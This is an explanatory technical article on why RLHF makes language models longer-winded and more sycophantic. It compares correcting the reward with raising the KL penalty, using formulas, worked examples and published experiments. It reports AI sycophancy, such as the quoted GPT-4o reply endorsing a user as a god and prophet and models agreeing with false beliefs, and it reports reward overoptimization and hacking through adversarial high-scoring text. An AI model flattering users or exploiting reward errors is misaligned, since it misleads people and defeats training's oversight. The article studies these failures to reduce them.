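# Correcting the reward for length and sycophancy, compared with strengthening the KL penalty

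## How preference training makes models longer and more agreeable

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its responses. It relies on people usually finding it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the method's origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control. Developers of chat assistants use many variants of RLHF, including some in which another AI model supplies the judgments.

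Preference training tends to make models write longer responses and agree with users more readily, because the preference judgments used in training favour both. To undo this, a developer can correct the reward that the training maximises or strengthen the KL penalty, a standard part of the method that keeps the model close to its starting point.

### The training pipeline

The best-known early use of preference training for general-purpose assistants is OpenAI's InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Their method has three steps.

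The first is supervised fine-tuning. Contractors wrote examples of good responses, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. Researchers usually keep a fixed copy of the resulting model as the reference policy and measure how far later training moves the model from it. "Policy" here means the language model seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

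In the second step the model answered each prompt several times and contractors ranked between four and nine of the responses. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairwise comparisons, so this is a cheap way to collect them. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. On these comparisons the researchers trained a reward model, which takes a prompt *x* and a response *y* and returns a single score, *r*(*x*, *y*). The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

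$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The left side is the probability that a labeler prefers the first response, and σ is the logistic function. Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labelers' choices as probable as possible. The calculation does not include their reasons, so if they chose the longer response somewhat more often, a reward model that adds points for length will fit the data better than one that does not.

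The third step is reinforcement learning. The policy writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the following quantity:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward. The second is the KL penalty, which grows as the policy π drifts from the reference policy. The KL coefficient β sets the penalty's weight. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which moves the policy in small steps toward responses whose reward is higher than a second network's estimate of the expected reward. The newer group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops that network and compares each response's reward with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt.

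A reward model can also be used without training the policy further. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N responses and the system returns the one with the highest score. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, treat N as another way to control optimization pressure, since a larger N selects from further into the high-scoring tail.

### What the KL penalty measures

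Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. To estimate it, one samples responses from the policy, subtracts each response's log probability under the reference policy from its log probability under the policy, and averages the differences. The divergence is zero if the two policies are identical, and large when the policy often gives responses that the reference policy would rarely give.

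Suppose a model has only two possible responses to a prompt, a short one and a long one, and the reference policy gives the short one 80% of the time. If training moves the policy to an even split, the divergence is

$$0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.8} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.2} \approx 0.22$$

If training reverses the original proportions, so that the long response appears 80% of the time, the divergence is about 0.83. In this example, the reward model scores the long response one point higher than the short one. The table gives the gain in average reward from each move and what remains after the penalty at two values of β.

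| Share of long responses | KL divergence | Gain in reward | Net gain, β = 0.1 | Net gain, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (reference policy) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| 80% | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.52 | −0.23 |

The larger shift adds more reward than penalty when the KL coefficient is small, but when the coefficient is large the penalty outweighs the gain, and the policy does better to stay closer to where it started. The figures would be the same if one response were wrong and the other right.

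The KL penalty keeps the policy close to the reference policy because the reward model learned from responses that resemble the reference policy's, and its scores become unreliable far from them. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit overoptimization, in which further training raises the measured reward but lowers real quality. The penalty also keeps the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

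The first researchers to apply RLHF to language models chose a KL budget, the amount of divergence the run was supposed to reach, and let a controller raise or lower β to hit it. By 2026, according to Lambert in *Lecture 10* of a course that accompanies the textbook, developers mostly used a small fixed β, and many recipes for reasoning and tool use had no KL penalty at all, including those for the large Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3. Lambert attributes this partly to the fact that a program can check many of the answers in such training, which makes the reward much harder to overoptimize than a learned one. No program can check whether a chat response is too wordy or too flattering, so overoptimization remains a problem where the reward comes from preferences. A developer whose recipe has no KL penalty would have to add one back before strengthening it.

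### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the KL-penalised objective has an exact solution, in which the best policy is the reference policy reweighted toward high-reward responses. One can run that relation backwards and write the reward in terms of the policy, as β times the logarithm of π(*y* | *x*) / π_ref(*y* | *x*), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards, so the extra term cancels. What is left is a loss that applies directly to pairs, with $y_w$ the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one:

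$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Minimising this loss makes preferred responses more likely and rejected ones less likely, relative to the reference policy. The coefficient β keeps its meaning. The method still learns from the same comparisons, so the policy can still pick up any bias they contain.

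### Length bias

Length bias is a reward model's or judge's preference for longer responses beyond what their content justifies. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) traced it through the whole training pipeline, using a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and three sets of comparisons: WebGPT (general questions with human judgments), Stack (technical questions from StackExchange, with preferences inferred from upvotes) and RLCD (machine-generated dialogues). The table gives average lengths in tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

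| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer response is the preferred one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Length before preference training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Length after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Length after DPO | 164 | 248 | 68 |

The WebGPT data are the closest to balanced between longer and shorter preferred responses, yet they produced the reward model most strongly tied to length and the largest growth in response length. Singhal and colleagues attribute this to which pairs the reward model learned. Its confidence stayed near zero on most pairs throughout training, and the longer response won in most of the pairs it learned easily. When the researchers compared only responses of similar length, 2% of the reward gain remained on WebGPT, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where responses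 were already close to the length limit.

One sample question is why adults do not roll out of bed. Before PPO, the model answered in a single sentence about muscle memory. After PPO, it wrote seven sentences, about 175 words, covering muscle control, discomfort, the danger of falling, medical conditions and medication. It concluded that the matter is mostly one of "choice and comfort", which is an odd explanation for how people move while asleep.

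Longer responses after PPO can also be better, as another sample from the same run shows. The question was which of four mixtures a strong magnet would separate. Before PPO, the model chose paper cups and plastic cups. After PPO, it correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, then added several sentences about the other options. Singhal and colleagues allow that length may be legitimate to optimise, since a longer response can be more informative.

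Those experiments used small models that are now several generations old, but people still favour longer and more complete answers. Lambert reports in *Lecture 9* that this is true of users of Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between two models' answers. In April 2025 Meta entered a special version of its Llama 4 Maverick model there, which gave long, enthusiastic answers full of emoji and reached second place. The version Meta released ranked far lower. Lambert also argues that presentation has real value, since preference training often turns a long block of prose into a definition followed by headings and lists, which makes the same facts easier to use.

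### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is endorsing what the user believes or wants to hear when an accurate or well-judged answer would be different. The user may state the belief or imply it, as in an example from Shapira and colleagues, "why do all these so-called experts lie about climate change?" Some researchers also use the word for excessive praise or emotional validation, even where no factual error is involved.

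Lambert gives an example from an April 2025 GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew within days. When a user said they felt like both a god and a prophet, the model replied, "That's incredibly powerful. You're stepping into something very big".

Less dramatic cases are common. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which users' simple statements of opinion, such as "I believe the answer is X", led models to agree with incorrect beliefs 63.7% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 46.6% to 95.1% across seven model families.

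Preference training makes models more agreeable partly because the human comparisons it uses favour agreement. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) described responses in Anthropic's helpfulness data by 23 features and estimated how well each one predicted the human choice. Agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most predictive. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen, so when the user is wrong, the data favour both agreeing with the user and correcting them.

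When a user proposes a correct answer and asks for confirmation, the model should confirm it, and a labeler who prefers the confirming response has judged well. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) therefore graded both validation and whether the user's claim was valid, across three preference datasets. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate. A raw count of agreement therefore overstates how much flattery models learn from the data. To avoid this problem, Shapira and colleagues measure agreement separately from accuracy and define sycophancy as agreement with a false belief that the prompt conveys.

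### Two places to intervene

A developer can change either the reward or the KL penalty in the training objective. The simplest reward-side correction replaces *r*(*x*, *y*) with *r*(*x*, *y*) − λ*b*(*x*, *y*), where *b* measures length or agreement and the correction weight λ sets the size of the penalty. Other corrections change the comparisons, the design of the reward model or the judge that supplies the preferences. The developer can instead leave the biased reward unchanged and raise β, the weight on the KL penalty.

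Either intervention can remove as much of the bias as one likes. A large enough β returns the model to the reference policy, which removes the added length along with everything gained from preference training. A large enough λ on length makes answers too short to be useful, and a large enough λ on agreement makes the model contradict users who are right. Comparing the interventions is informative only if both remove the same amount of bias, for example if two runs end at the same average length or the same rate of agreement with false claims. The better intervention is then the one that keeps more of the helpfulness that training added over the reference policy.

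This comparison needs a measure of helpfulness that does not share the reward's bias. Singhal and colleagues scored their models with AI judges and warned that those judges might also favour length. If they do, a response that loses only its padding will get a lower score.

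## Why a stronger KL penalty shrinks the bias and the benefit together

The exact solution that DPO is based on predicts how much of the bias and the improvement remain at each value of the KL coefficient β. Raising β shrinks both. Subtracting a correction for the bias from the reward can remove the bias and keep the improvement if the correction is the right size.

### The optimal policy

For each prompt, a single policy maximises the average reward minus the KL penalty:

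$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

This policy multiplies each response's reference probability by a weight, $e^{r/\beta}$, that grows exponentially with the reward. Dividing by *Z*(*x*), the average weight under the reference policy, makes the probabilities add up to one.

The proof, which *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) sets out in a few lines, starts by writing the reward as β times the logarithm of its own weight. The reward and the penalty are then both logarithms and combine into one:

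$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}}{\pi}\right] = \beta \log Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The term β log *Z* is the same for every policy. The divergence from π\* is zero when π equals π\* and positive otherwise, so π\* is the only policy that maximizes the objective.

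In the previous section's two-response example, the long response starts at 20% and scores one point higher than the short one. At β = 1, this advantage multiplies the long response's odds by 2.7, and its share rises to 40%. At β = 0.1, it multiplies the odds by about 22,000, and the share exceeds 99.9%.

Physicists know this formula as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), control theorists also derived it, and researchers working on language models largely rediscovered it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the reference policy as a prior belief and the exponential weight as evidence. β then sets how much the evidence counts, and it applies equally whether a high score comes from accuracy or from the labelers' preference for long answers.

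*GARDO* (2025), which concerns image generators, uses the formula to compare two responses:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

If the reference policy gives two responses equal probability, the one with the higher reward becomes more likely at every positive β. So if a length bias scores a padded answer above a better concise one, a larger β narrows the gap between their probabilities but leaves the padded answer more likely. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) allows the weight on the reward to favour low-scoring responses, but only for rewards that may be severely misaligned.

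### Which behaviours increase

Shapira and colleagues used the formula to work out which behaviours preference training makes more common. Let *g*(*x*, *y*) measure any behaviour, for example 1 if the response agrees with a false belief and 0 if it does not. The average of *g* under the optimal policy is the reference policy's average of *g* times the weight, divided by *Z*. Subtracting the reference policy's own average of *g* gives

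$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big(g,\, e^{r/\beta}\big)}{Z}$$

A behaviour therefore becomes more common exactly when it correlates positively with the exponential weight among the reference policy's own responses, whether or not it causes the high scores. If a model's accurate answers tend to be its longer ones, a reward for accuracy alone will lengthen its responses.

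For a yes/no behaviour that the reference policy shows with probability *p*, the change in that probability is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at 50% and close to zero near 0% and 100%. A model that almost always corrects a misconception before preference training will therefore become only slightly more sycophantic about it, unless the rare agreeing responses score far higher than the corrections.

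When β is large compared with the spread of rewards, the weight is close to 1 + *r*/β, and the result simplifies:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[g] \approx \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}(g, r)}{\beta}$$

Doubling the KL coefficient β halves the change in the average of *g* but cannot reverse it, because the covariance between *g* and the reward does not depend on β. This is true whether *g* measures sycophancy or helpfulness, so a stronger KL penalty cuts the gains in both by the same proportion.

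A reward-side correction changes the covariances themselves. Subtracting λ*b* from the reward lowers the reward's covariance with the bias *b* by λVar(*b*), and its covariance with quality by λ times the covariance of quality and *b*. The correction therefore doesn't reduce quality if quality and the bias are unrelated in the reference policy's responses, but it does reduce it somewhat if better responses also tend to be longer or more agreeable.

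### A worked example

Suppose quality and length are independent yes/no features, each present in half of the reference policy's responses and each adding one point to the reward. At β = 1, each feature multiplies a response's weight by 2.72. The odds of each feature rise from 1:1 to 2.72:1, so 73% of responses have each feature. The table gives the KL divergence in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

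| Setting | High-quality responses | Long responses | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| β = 1 | 73% | 73% | 0.22 |
| β = 1.46 | 66% | 66% | 0.11 |
| β = 3 | 58% | 58% | 0.03 |
| β = 1, length bonus subtracted | 73% | 50% | 0.11 |

Raising the KL penalty β to 3 removes about two thirds of the added length and the same share of the added quality. No finite β brings length back to 50%, but subtracting the length bonus from the reward does, and quality stays at 73%.

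Correcting the reward also produces more high-quality responses than raising β when both methods reach the same length. A length penalty of two thirds of a point at β = 1 leaves 58% of responses long, as β = 3 does without the correction, but 73% of responses are high quality instead of 58%. At an equal KL divergence of 0.11, 73% of responses are high quality with the corrected reward and 66% with the uncorrected one. A developer who corrects the reward could also lower β to about 0.66, which would bring the divergence back to 0.22 and raise the share of high-quality responses to 82%.

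*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports a similar pattern in real training. The experimenters fine-tuned a reward model to stop it overestimating unfamiliar responses. With the original reward model, policies trained with a KL penalty did much better than those trained without one, but with the corrected model, those trained without the penalty did better. The correction targeted overestimation in general rather than length or agreement, so the result supports only the broader idea that a more accurate reward needs a weaker KL penalty.

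### When longer answers are partly better

The example assumes that length is worth nothing. Suppose instead that half of the length bonus is deserved, because longer responses often contain useful detail. High quality is then truly worth one point and length half a point, but the reward model still gives a full point for each. The last column below shows the average true value minus the KL divergence, which is what the training objective at β = 1 would measure if the reward were correct.

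| Setting | High-quality responses | Long responses | Average true value | True value minus KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1, no correction | 73% | 73% | 1.10 | 0.875 |
| β = 1, half the bonus subtracted | 73% | 62% | 1.04 | 0.901 |
| β = 1, full bonus subtracted | 73% | 50% | 0.98 | 0.870 |
| β = 1.33, no correction | 68% | 68% | 1.02 | 0.887 |
| β = 3, no correction | 58% | 58% | 0.87 | 0.846 |

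Subtracting half the bonus gives the best result. Subtracting all of it overcorrects: the policy stops adding useful detail, and the result is slightly worse than with no correction. Raising β slightly, to 1.33, gives a better result than the full subtraction, but raising it to 3 gives the worst result in the table.

Ranked only by average true value, the uncorrected policy comes first, because in this example extra length can help and never does harm. The ranking could change if padding wasted the reader's time. Either way, a developer has to know roughly how much of the length bonus is deserved before choosing λ, and preference data do not directly contain that number.

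### Reward scale and the KL coefficient

The optimal policy depends on the reward only through *r*/β. Multiplying every reward by *c* has the same effect as dividing β by *c*, so a correction that changes the scale of the reward also changes the effective strength of the KL penalty.

*Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Barke, 2026) studies a case where the KL penalty's relative weight falls by accident. Some training methods give a model hints so that it finds more correct answers to hard problems. If the hints make all rewarded responses α times as common and the training does not adjust for this, the reward is in effect α times as large. The KL penalty stays the same, so its relative weight falls by a factor of α. Changing the learning rate cannot undo this, because the objective is different.

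Kim and Barke simulated training with values of α from 1/16 to 64. When α was above 1, the objective training actually followed kept rising, while the intended objective peaked around step 70 and then fell. Training with α below 1 levelled off at a much lower reward.

Correcting the reward can have the same side effect. If a new reward model removes the length bonus but also halves the points for quality, the share of high-quality responses in the worked example drops from 73% to 62%. An experimenter who compared the two runs at the same β might conclude that removing length bias reduces helpfulness, when the drop comes from a KL penalty that is in effect twice as strong.

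The opposite error can make the correction look better than it is. If the training code divides rewards by their standard deviation, removing the length bonus shrinks that deviation from 0.71 to 0.5, which makes each remaining point count for more. Quality would then rise from 80% to 88%. Experimenters can avoid both mistakes by trying several values of β with each reward, or by comparing runs that end at the same KL divergence.

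Best-of-N sampling does not have this problem because it uses only the ranking of the responses, which stays the same when the reward is rescaled. Shapira and colleagues proved a version of the covariance result for best-of-N, in which a power of the response's reward percentile replaces the exponential weight.

### Rare responses with extreme scores

Raising β cannot reverse the direction of a change when optimization is weak, but it can under stronger optimization, as Shapira and colleagues show with a constructed example. Suppose half of the reference policy's responses agree with a user's false belief, and all of them score 1. The other half correct the user. Of these corrections, 99% score 0 and the best 1% score 10.

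Agreement has a higher average score than correction (1 against 0.1), so with a KL coefficient (β) of 5 the policy becomes more agreeable and agrees 53% of the time. At β = 1, the few excellent corrections outweigh everything else because the weighting is exponential, and agreement falls to about 1%. Raising β from 1 to 5 to reduce sycophancy would therefore increase it.

If the rare high scores belong to agreeing responses instead, a stronger KL penalty changes an increase in sycophancy into a slight decrease. To predict the effect of a given β, one therefore needs to know the highest scores among both agreeing and non-agreeing responses, as well as the average reward for agreement.

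### Training stops short of the optimum

The formula gives the optimal policy, which a training run only approaches. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) uses the identity from the proof to measure the shortfall, which is exactly β times the KL divergence between the trained policy and the optimal one. Even when the shortfall is small, the trained policy can behave noticeably differently from the optimal one. In the earlier two-response example at β = 1, the optimal share of long responses is 40%, but a run that ended at 50% would fall short by only 0.02 points.

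Training can stop short partly because its signal fades. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that when a reward model gives nearly the same score to all the responses a policy typically produces, the gradient of the KL-penalised objective almost vanishes. The policy may then barely change in a run of ordinary length, whatever the formula predicts for its β.

The result also depends on how training reaches a given penalty strength. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares two schedules that should reach the same optimum. In the first, the experimenters kept β fixed and periodically replaced the reference policy with the current policy. Each round multiplies in another factor of $e^{r/\beta}$, so after *i* rounds the optimum is the same as for the original reference policy with a coefficient of β/*i*.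 In the second, they kept the original reference policy and lowered the coefficient to β/*i* in steps. This worked better than a fixed β, but resetting the reference policy worked better still. The paper's explanation is that each reset keeps the policy near the region where the reward model had just proved reliable.

Researchers can also approximate the optimal policy without training. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew 8,192 responses per prompt from the reference policy and reweighted them by the exponential formula. This separates the effect of β from the effects of the training algorithm. The method can only reweight responses already in the sample, which limits the KL divergence to about 9 nats.

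### Heavy-tailed reward errors

The formula also requires *Z*, the average exponential weight, to be finite. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) examine what happens when it is not. They treat the reward as true value plus an error, and ask how often the error is extremely large. If the reward is unlimited and heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of large values falls more slowly than any exponential curve, *Z* is infinite at every β and no optimal policy exists.

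Kwa and colleagues proved that in this case, for any target average reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches the target within the limit. Their construction makes enormous scores slightly more common. For instance, suppose a reference response scores above *t* with probability 1/*t*³. Raising the probability of a score above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% adds at least 10 points to the average reward and 0.15 nats to the KL divergence. Instead raising the probability of a score above a million from one in a billion billion to one in 100,000 also adds at least 10 points, but increases the KL divergence by only 0.0003 nats. If the probability fell exponentially, as $e^{-t}$, each of these changes would increase it by about 10 nats.

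If the extreme scores are errors, a policy that earns high reward from them is no better than the reference policy in true value, and no KL penalty, however strong, rules it out. If errors are instead light-tailed and independent of true value, lowering β, the weight on the KL penalty, lets true value grow without limit.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models of the time, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, to see which case applies. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and 16,000 chat-model responses with the larger one. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, with one ambiguous result. They also searched for token sequences that would get wrongly high scores from the larger model. Using the best of these 1% of the time would require over 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. They did not search every sequence, and they doubt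 that real errors are independent of true value, because small reward models show overoptimization even with light tails.

Ordinary length bias and agreement bias are unlikely to be heavy-tailed, because there are limits to how long a response can be and how much it can agree with a user. The proof matters more for strange text that a reward model scores very highly. Kwa and colleagues point out that limiting the reward to a fixed range prevents the failure, but this can hide real differences between very good responses.

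In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced KL with Rényi divergence, a family of measures that respond more strongly to large increases in a response's probability. They proved that limiting this divergence keeps the average reward finite when rewards are heavy-tailed. In experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with adversarial token sequences, the stronger members of the family kept the measured reward closer to real quality than KL did.

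### The chi-squared alternative

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the KL penalty is too weak even when rewards are bounded. The KL penalty averages the logarithm of the ratio π/π_ref over the policy's responses, while a chi-squared penalty averages the ratio itself. A response that has become 1,000 times as probable counts as about 7 in the KL average and as 1,000 in the chi-squared average.

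Huang and colleagues add the chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty. If rewards range from 0 to *R*, the optimal policy under KL alone can make a response up to about $e^{R/\beta}$ times as probable as it was before training. The combined penalty limits this factor to roughly 1 + *R*/β. With *R* = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is about 22,000 under KL alone and about 11 under the combined penalty.

They illustrate the difference with one prompt and four possible responses. The reference policy gives a decent response, worth half a point, 50% of the time. Two other responses are rare: one is excellent and worth one point, and the other is worthless. The fourth is also worthless and makes up the rest. Suppose each rare response has a probability of 1 in 2,000 and the developer collects 1,000 comparisons. There is about a 14% chance that neither appears in the data, and the reward model may then mistake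 the rare worthless response for the excellent one.

At β = 0.05, the KL-penalised policy gives the rare worthless response 96% of the time. With the best choice of β, it gives the decent response 94% of the time, compared with 99% under the combined penalty. This gap is modest with 1,000 comparisons, but Huang and colleagues prove that it matters more as data grow, because the error shrinks far more slowly under the KL penalty alone.

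They also compared the combined penalty with ordinary DPO on summarising Reddit posts, using a 1-billion-parameter model and GPT-4o as the judge. With the standard β of 0.05 and one pass through the data, the combined penalty won 56.5% of comparisons against a baseline and DPO won 55.8%. After four passes, the win rates were 48.0% and 38.0%. With β = 0.005, DPO fell to 14.7% after one pass and 0.5% after four, while the combined penalty stayed above 50%. The combined penalty made training much less sensitive to a β that was too small, but helped little when β was already well chosen.

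Huang and colleagues' guarantee covers errors that come from too little data, but not biases in the preferences themselves. They define the true reward as whatever explains the labelers' choices, so if labelers favour long or agreeable responses, length and agreement are part of the true reward. In the worked example, quality and length add the same amount to the reward and are equally common in the reference policy. Training with any penalty that depends only on how far each response's probability has moved, whether KL, Rényi or chi-squared, will therefore raise both by the same amount.

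## What happened when experimenters raised the KL coefficient

Experiments mostly support the prediction that a stronger KL penalty reduces helpfulness. Its effect on length is much less consistent, and none of the experiments below that varied the KL coefficient β measured sycophancy.

### Tripling the coefficient

Singhal and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a stronger KL penalty reduces length bias. Their standard PPO runs on WebGPT, Stack and RLCD used β = 0.04. They then raised β to 0.12 because they expected a policy closer to the reference policy to stay closer to its original output length. Training did not converge at values above 0.12.

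The experimenters judged helpfulness with AlpacaFarm, a simulator in which 12 annotators built on OpenAI models choose between two responses. The annotators compared each run with standard PPO on 500 prompts per dataset, and a score below 50% means they preferred standard PPO. The sampling error on each score is about two percentage points. The table gives each run's average length in tokens and its score. "Failed" marks runs in which the reward did not rise during training.

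| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 100, 42% | 203, 42% | 59, 37% |
| Standard PPO, β = 0.04 | 230, 50% | 257, 50% | 94, 50% |
| PPO, β = 0.12 | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
| Reward scaling | 128, 49% | 249, 46% | 82, 41% |
| Length penalty | failed | failed | 72, 44% |
| Long responses omitted | 127, 48% | failed | failed |

Raising the KL coefficient lost a similar share of the score that standard PPO had gained in all three settings: 5 of 8 points on WebGPT, 5 of 8 on Stack and 7 of 13 on RLCD. Its effect on length varied far more. It removed 110 of the 130 tokens that PPO had added on WebGPT but only 7 of 54 on Stack, and it made responses three tokens longer on RLCD. The Stack figure probably understates the effect, because responses in both runs were close to the 256-token limit.

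With the higher coefficient, the share of the reward gain that length could not explain rose from 2% to 15% on WebGPT and from 53% to 57% on Stack, but fell from 27% to 19% on RLCD.

On WebGPT, the stronger KL penalty reduced length's share of the reward gain mainly by making the policy learn less about length. The total gain fell from 0.82 to 0.20, while the part unrelated to length rose only from 0.02 to 0.03, so the policy learned almost nothing besides length at either setting. On RLCD, the part unrelated to length fell by about half, from 0.25 to 0.12.

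These runs lasted 150 to 200 steps, so the policies they produced may not match the formula for the optimal policy. In the standard runs, KL divergence usually fell during the second half of training, after the policy had raised its reward and the penalty began to move it back toward the reference model. Singhal and colleagues tried runs of up to 400 steps and generally found no further improvement in reward or preference.

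### Penalising length in the same setup

The length penalty in the table replaces the reward *r* with

$$r + \sigma\left(1 - \frac{\text{length}}{N}\right)$$

where *N* is close to the average length before PPO and σ is a running estimate of the reward's standard deviation. A response of length *N* keeps its score, and one twice as long loses one standard deviation.

On RLCD, where the length-penalty run converged, it can be compared fairly cleanly with the run that used a higher KL coefficient (β = 0.12). Both runs ended with an average reward of 5.20 and nearly the same preference score, 44% with the length penalty and 43% with the higher KL coefficient. Responses averaged 72 tokens with the length penalty and 97 with the higher KL coefficient. At similar helpfulness, the length penalty removed 22 of the 35 tokens that PPO had added, while the higher KL coefficient removed none.

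On WebGPT and Stack, the length penalty kept the reward from rising. Singhal and colleagues tried several variants, including a penalty that applied only above a threshold, and found that stricter versions generally made convergence harder. They take this as a sign that PPO relied heavily on length. If a reward model has learned little besides length, subtracting length leaves a signal too weak to train on.

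Omitting long responses changes which samples PPO learns from without changing the reward. The researchers replaced each response that exceeded a length threshold with another from the same batch. On WebGPT, the resulting responses averaged 127 tokens and scored 48%. This was a smaller drop than the higher KL coefficient caused at a similar length, but the difference is within sampling error.

### Whether reward scaling is a correction

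Reward scaling, which subtracts a running average from each reward and divides the result by the running standard deviation, gave the best result on WebGPT at a reduced length, with 128 tokens at 49%. This change to the reward appears to have removed most of the added length without reducing quality.

Scaling the reward probably doesn't count as correcting it, because scaling never changes which of two responses scores higher. A padded answer that outscored a concise one still does. Dividing the reward by its standard deviation σ while holding the KL coefficient β fixed has the same effect as multiplying β by σ, and subtracting the average doesn't change the optimum. Singhal and colleagues report that σ stayed roughly constant during training, so the scaled run was in effect a run with a different constant β.

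The WebGPT numbers fit that reading. Average reward ended at −0.05 with scaling and −0.06 with β = 0.12, compared with 0.25 for standard PPO. Lengths were 128 tokens with scaling and 120 with the higher β. The preference scores, 49% and 45%, differ by little more than sampling error. On Stack, the two methods were again almost indistinguishable. These results are better evidence that the choice of β matters than that correcting the reward outperforms raising β.

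### Changing the reward model's data

Singhal and colleagues also changed the reward model's training comparisons. For balancing, they discarded pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often at every size of length difference. For augmentation, they added 25% more pairs, each ranking a response to the prompt above a response to a different prompt. These pairs teach the reward model to check whether a response is relevant, and they also weakened the link between reward and length. Accuracy in the table is the share of held-out comparisons that the reward model predicts correctly.

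| Dataset | Comparisons | Accuracy | Correlation with length | Tokens after PPO | Score against standard PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | original | 61.5% | 0.72 | 230 | 50% |
| WebGPT | balanced | 52.6% | −0.13 | – | – |
| WebGPT | augmented | 62.5% | 0.35 | 139 | 49% |
| Stack | original | 70% | 0.55 | 257 | 50% |
| Stack | balanced | 61.9% | −0.09 | 148 | 57% |
| Stack | augmented | 72.6% | 0.37 | 256 | 58% |
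| RLCD | original | 80% | 0.67 | 94 | 50% |
| RLCD | balanced | 73.1% | 0.62 | 82 | 44% |
| RLCD | augmented | 80% | 0.43 | 112 | 44% |

With balancing on Stack, the policy wrote 148 tokens per response, fewer than the 203 it wrote before PPO, and annotators preferred its responses to those from standard PPO 57% of the time. Raising β pulls the policy back toward its original length, so it is unlikely to make responses this short.

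The balanced reward model was also eight points less accurate than the original. Held-out comparisons have the same length bias as the training data, so a reward model that ignores length will be marked wrong on some of them. Accuracy on these comparisons is therefore a poor guide to which reward model will train the better policy. On WebGPT, though, the balanced reward model was barely better than chance, which suggests that the original had learned little apart from length.

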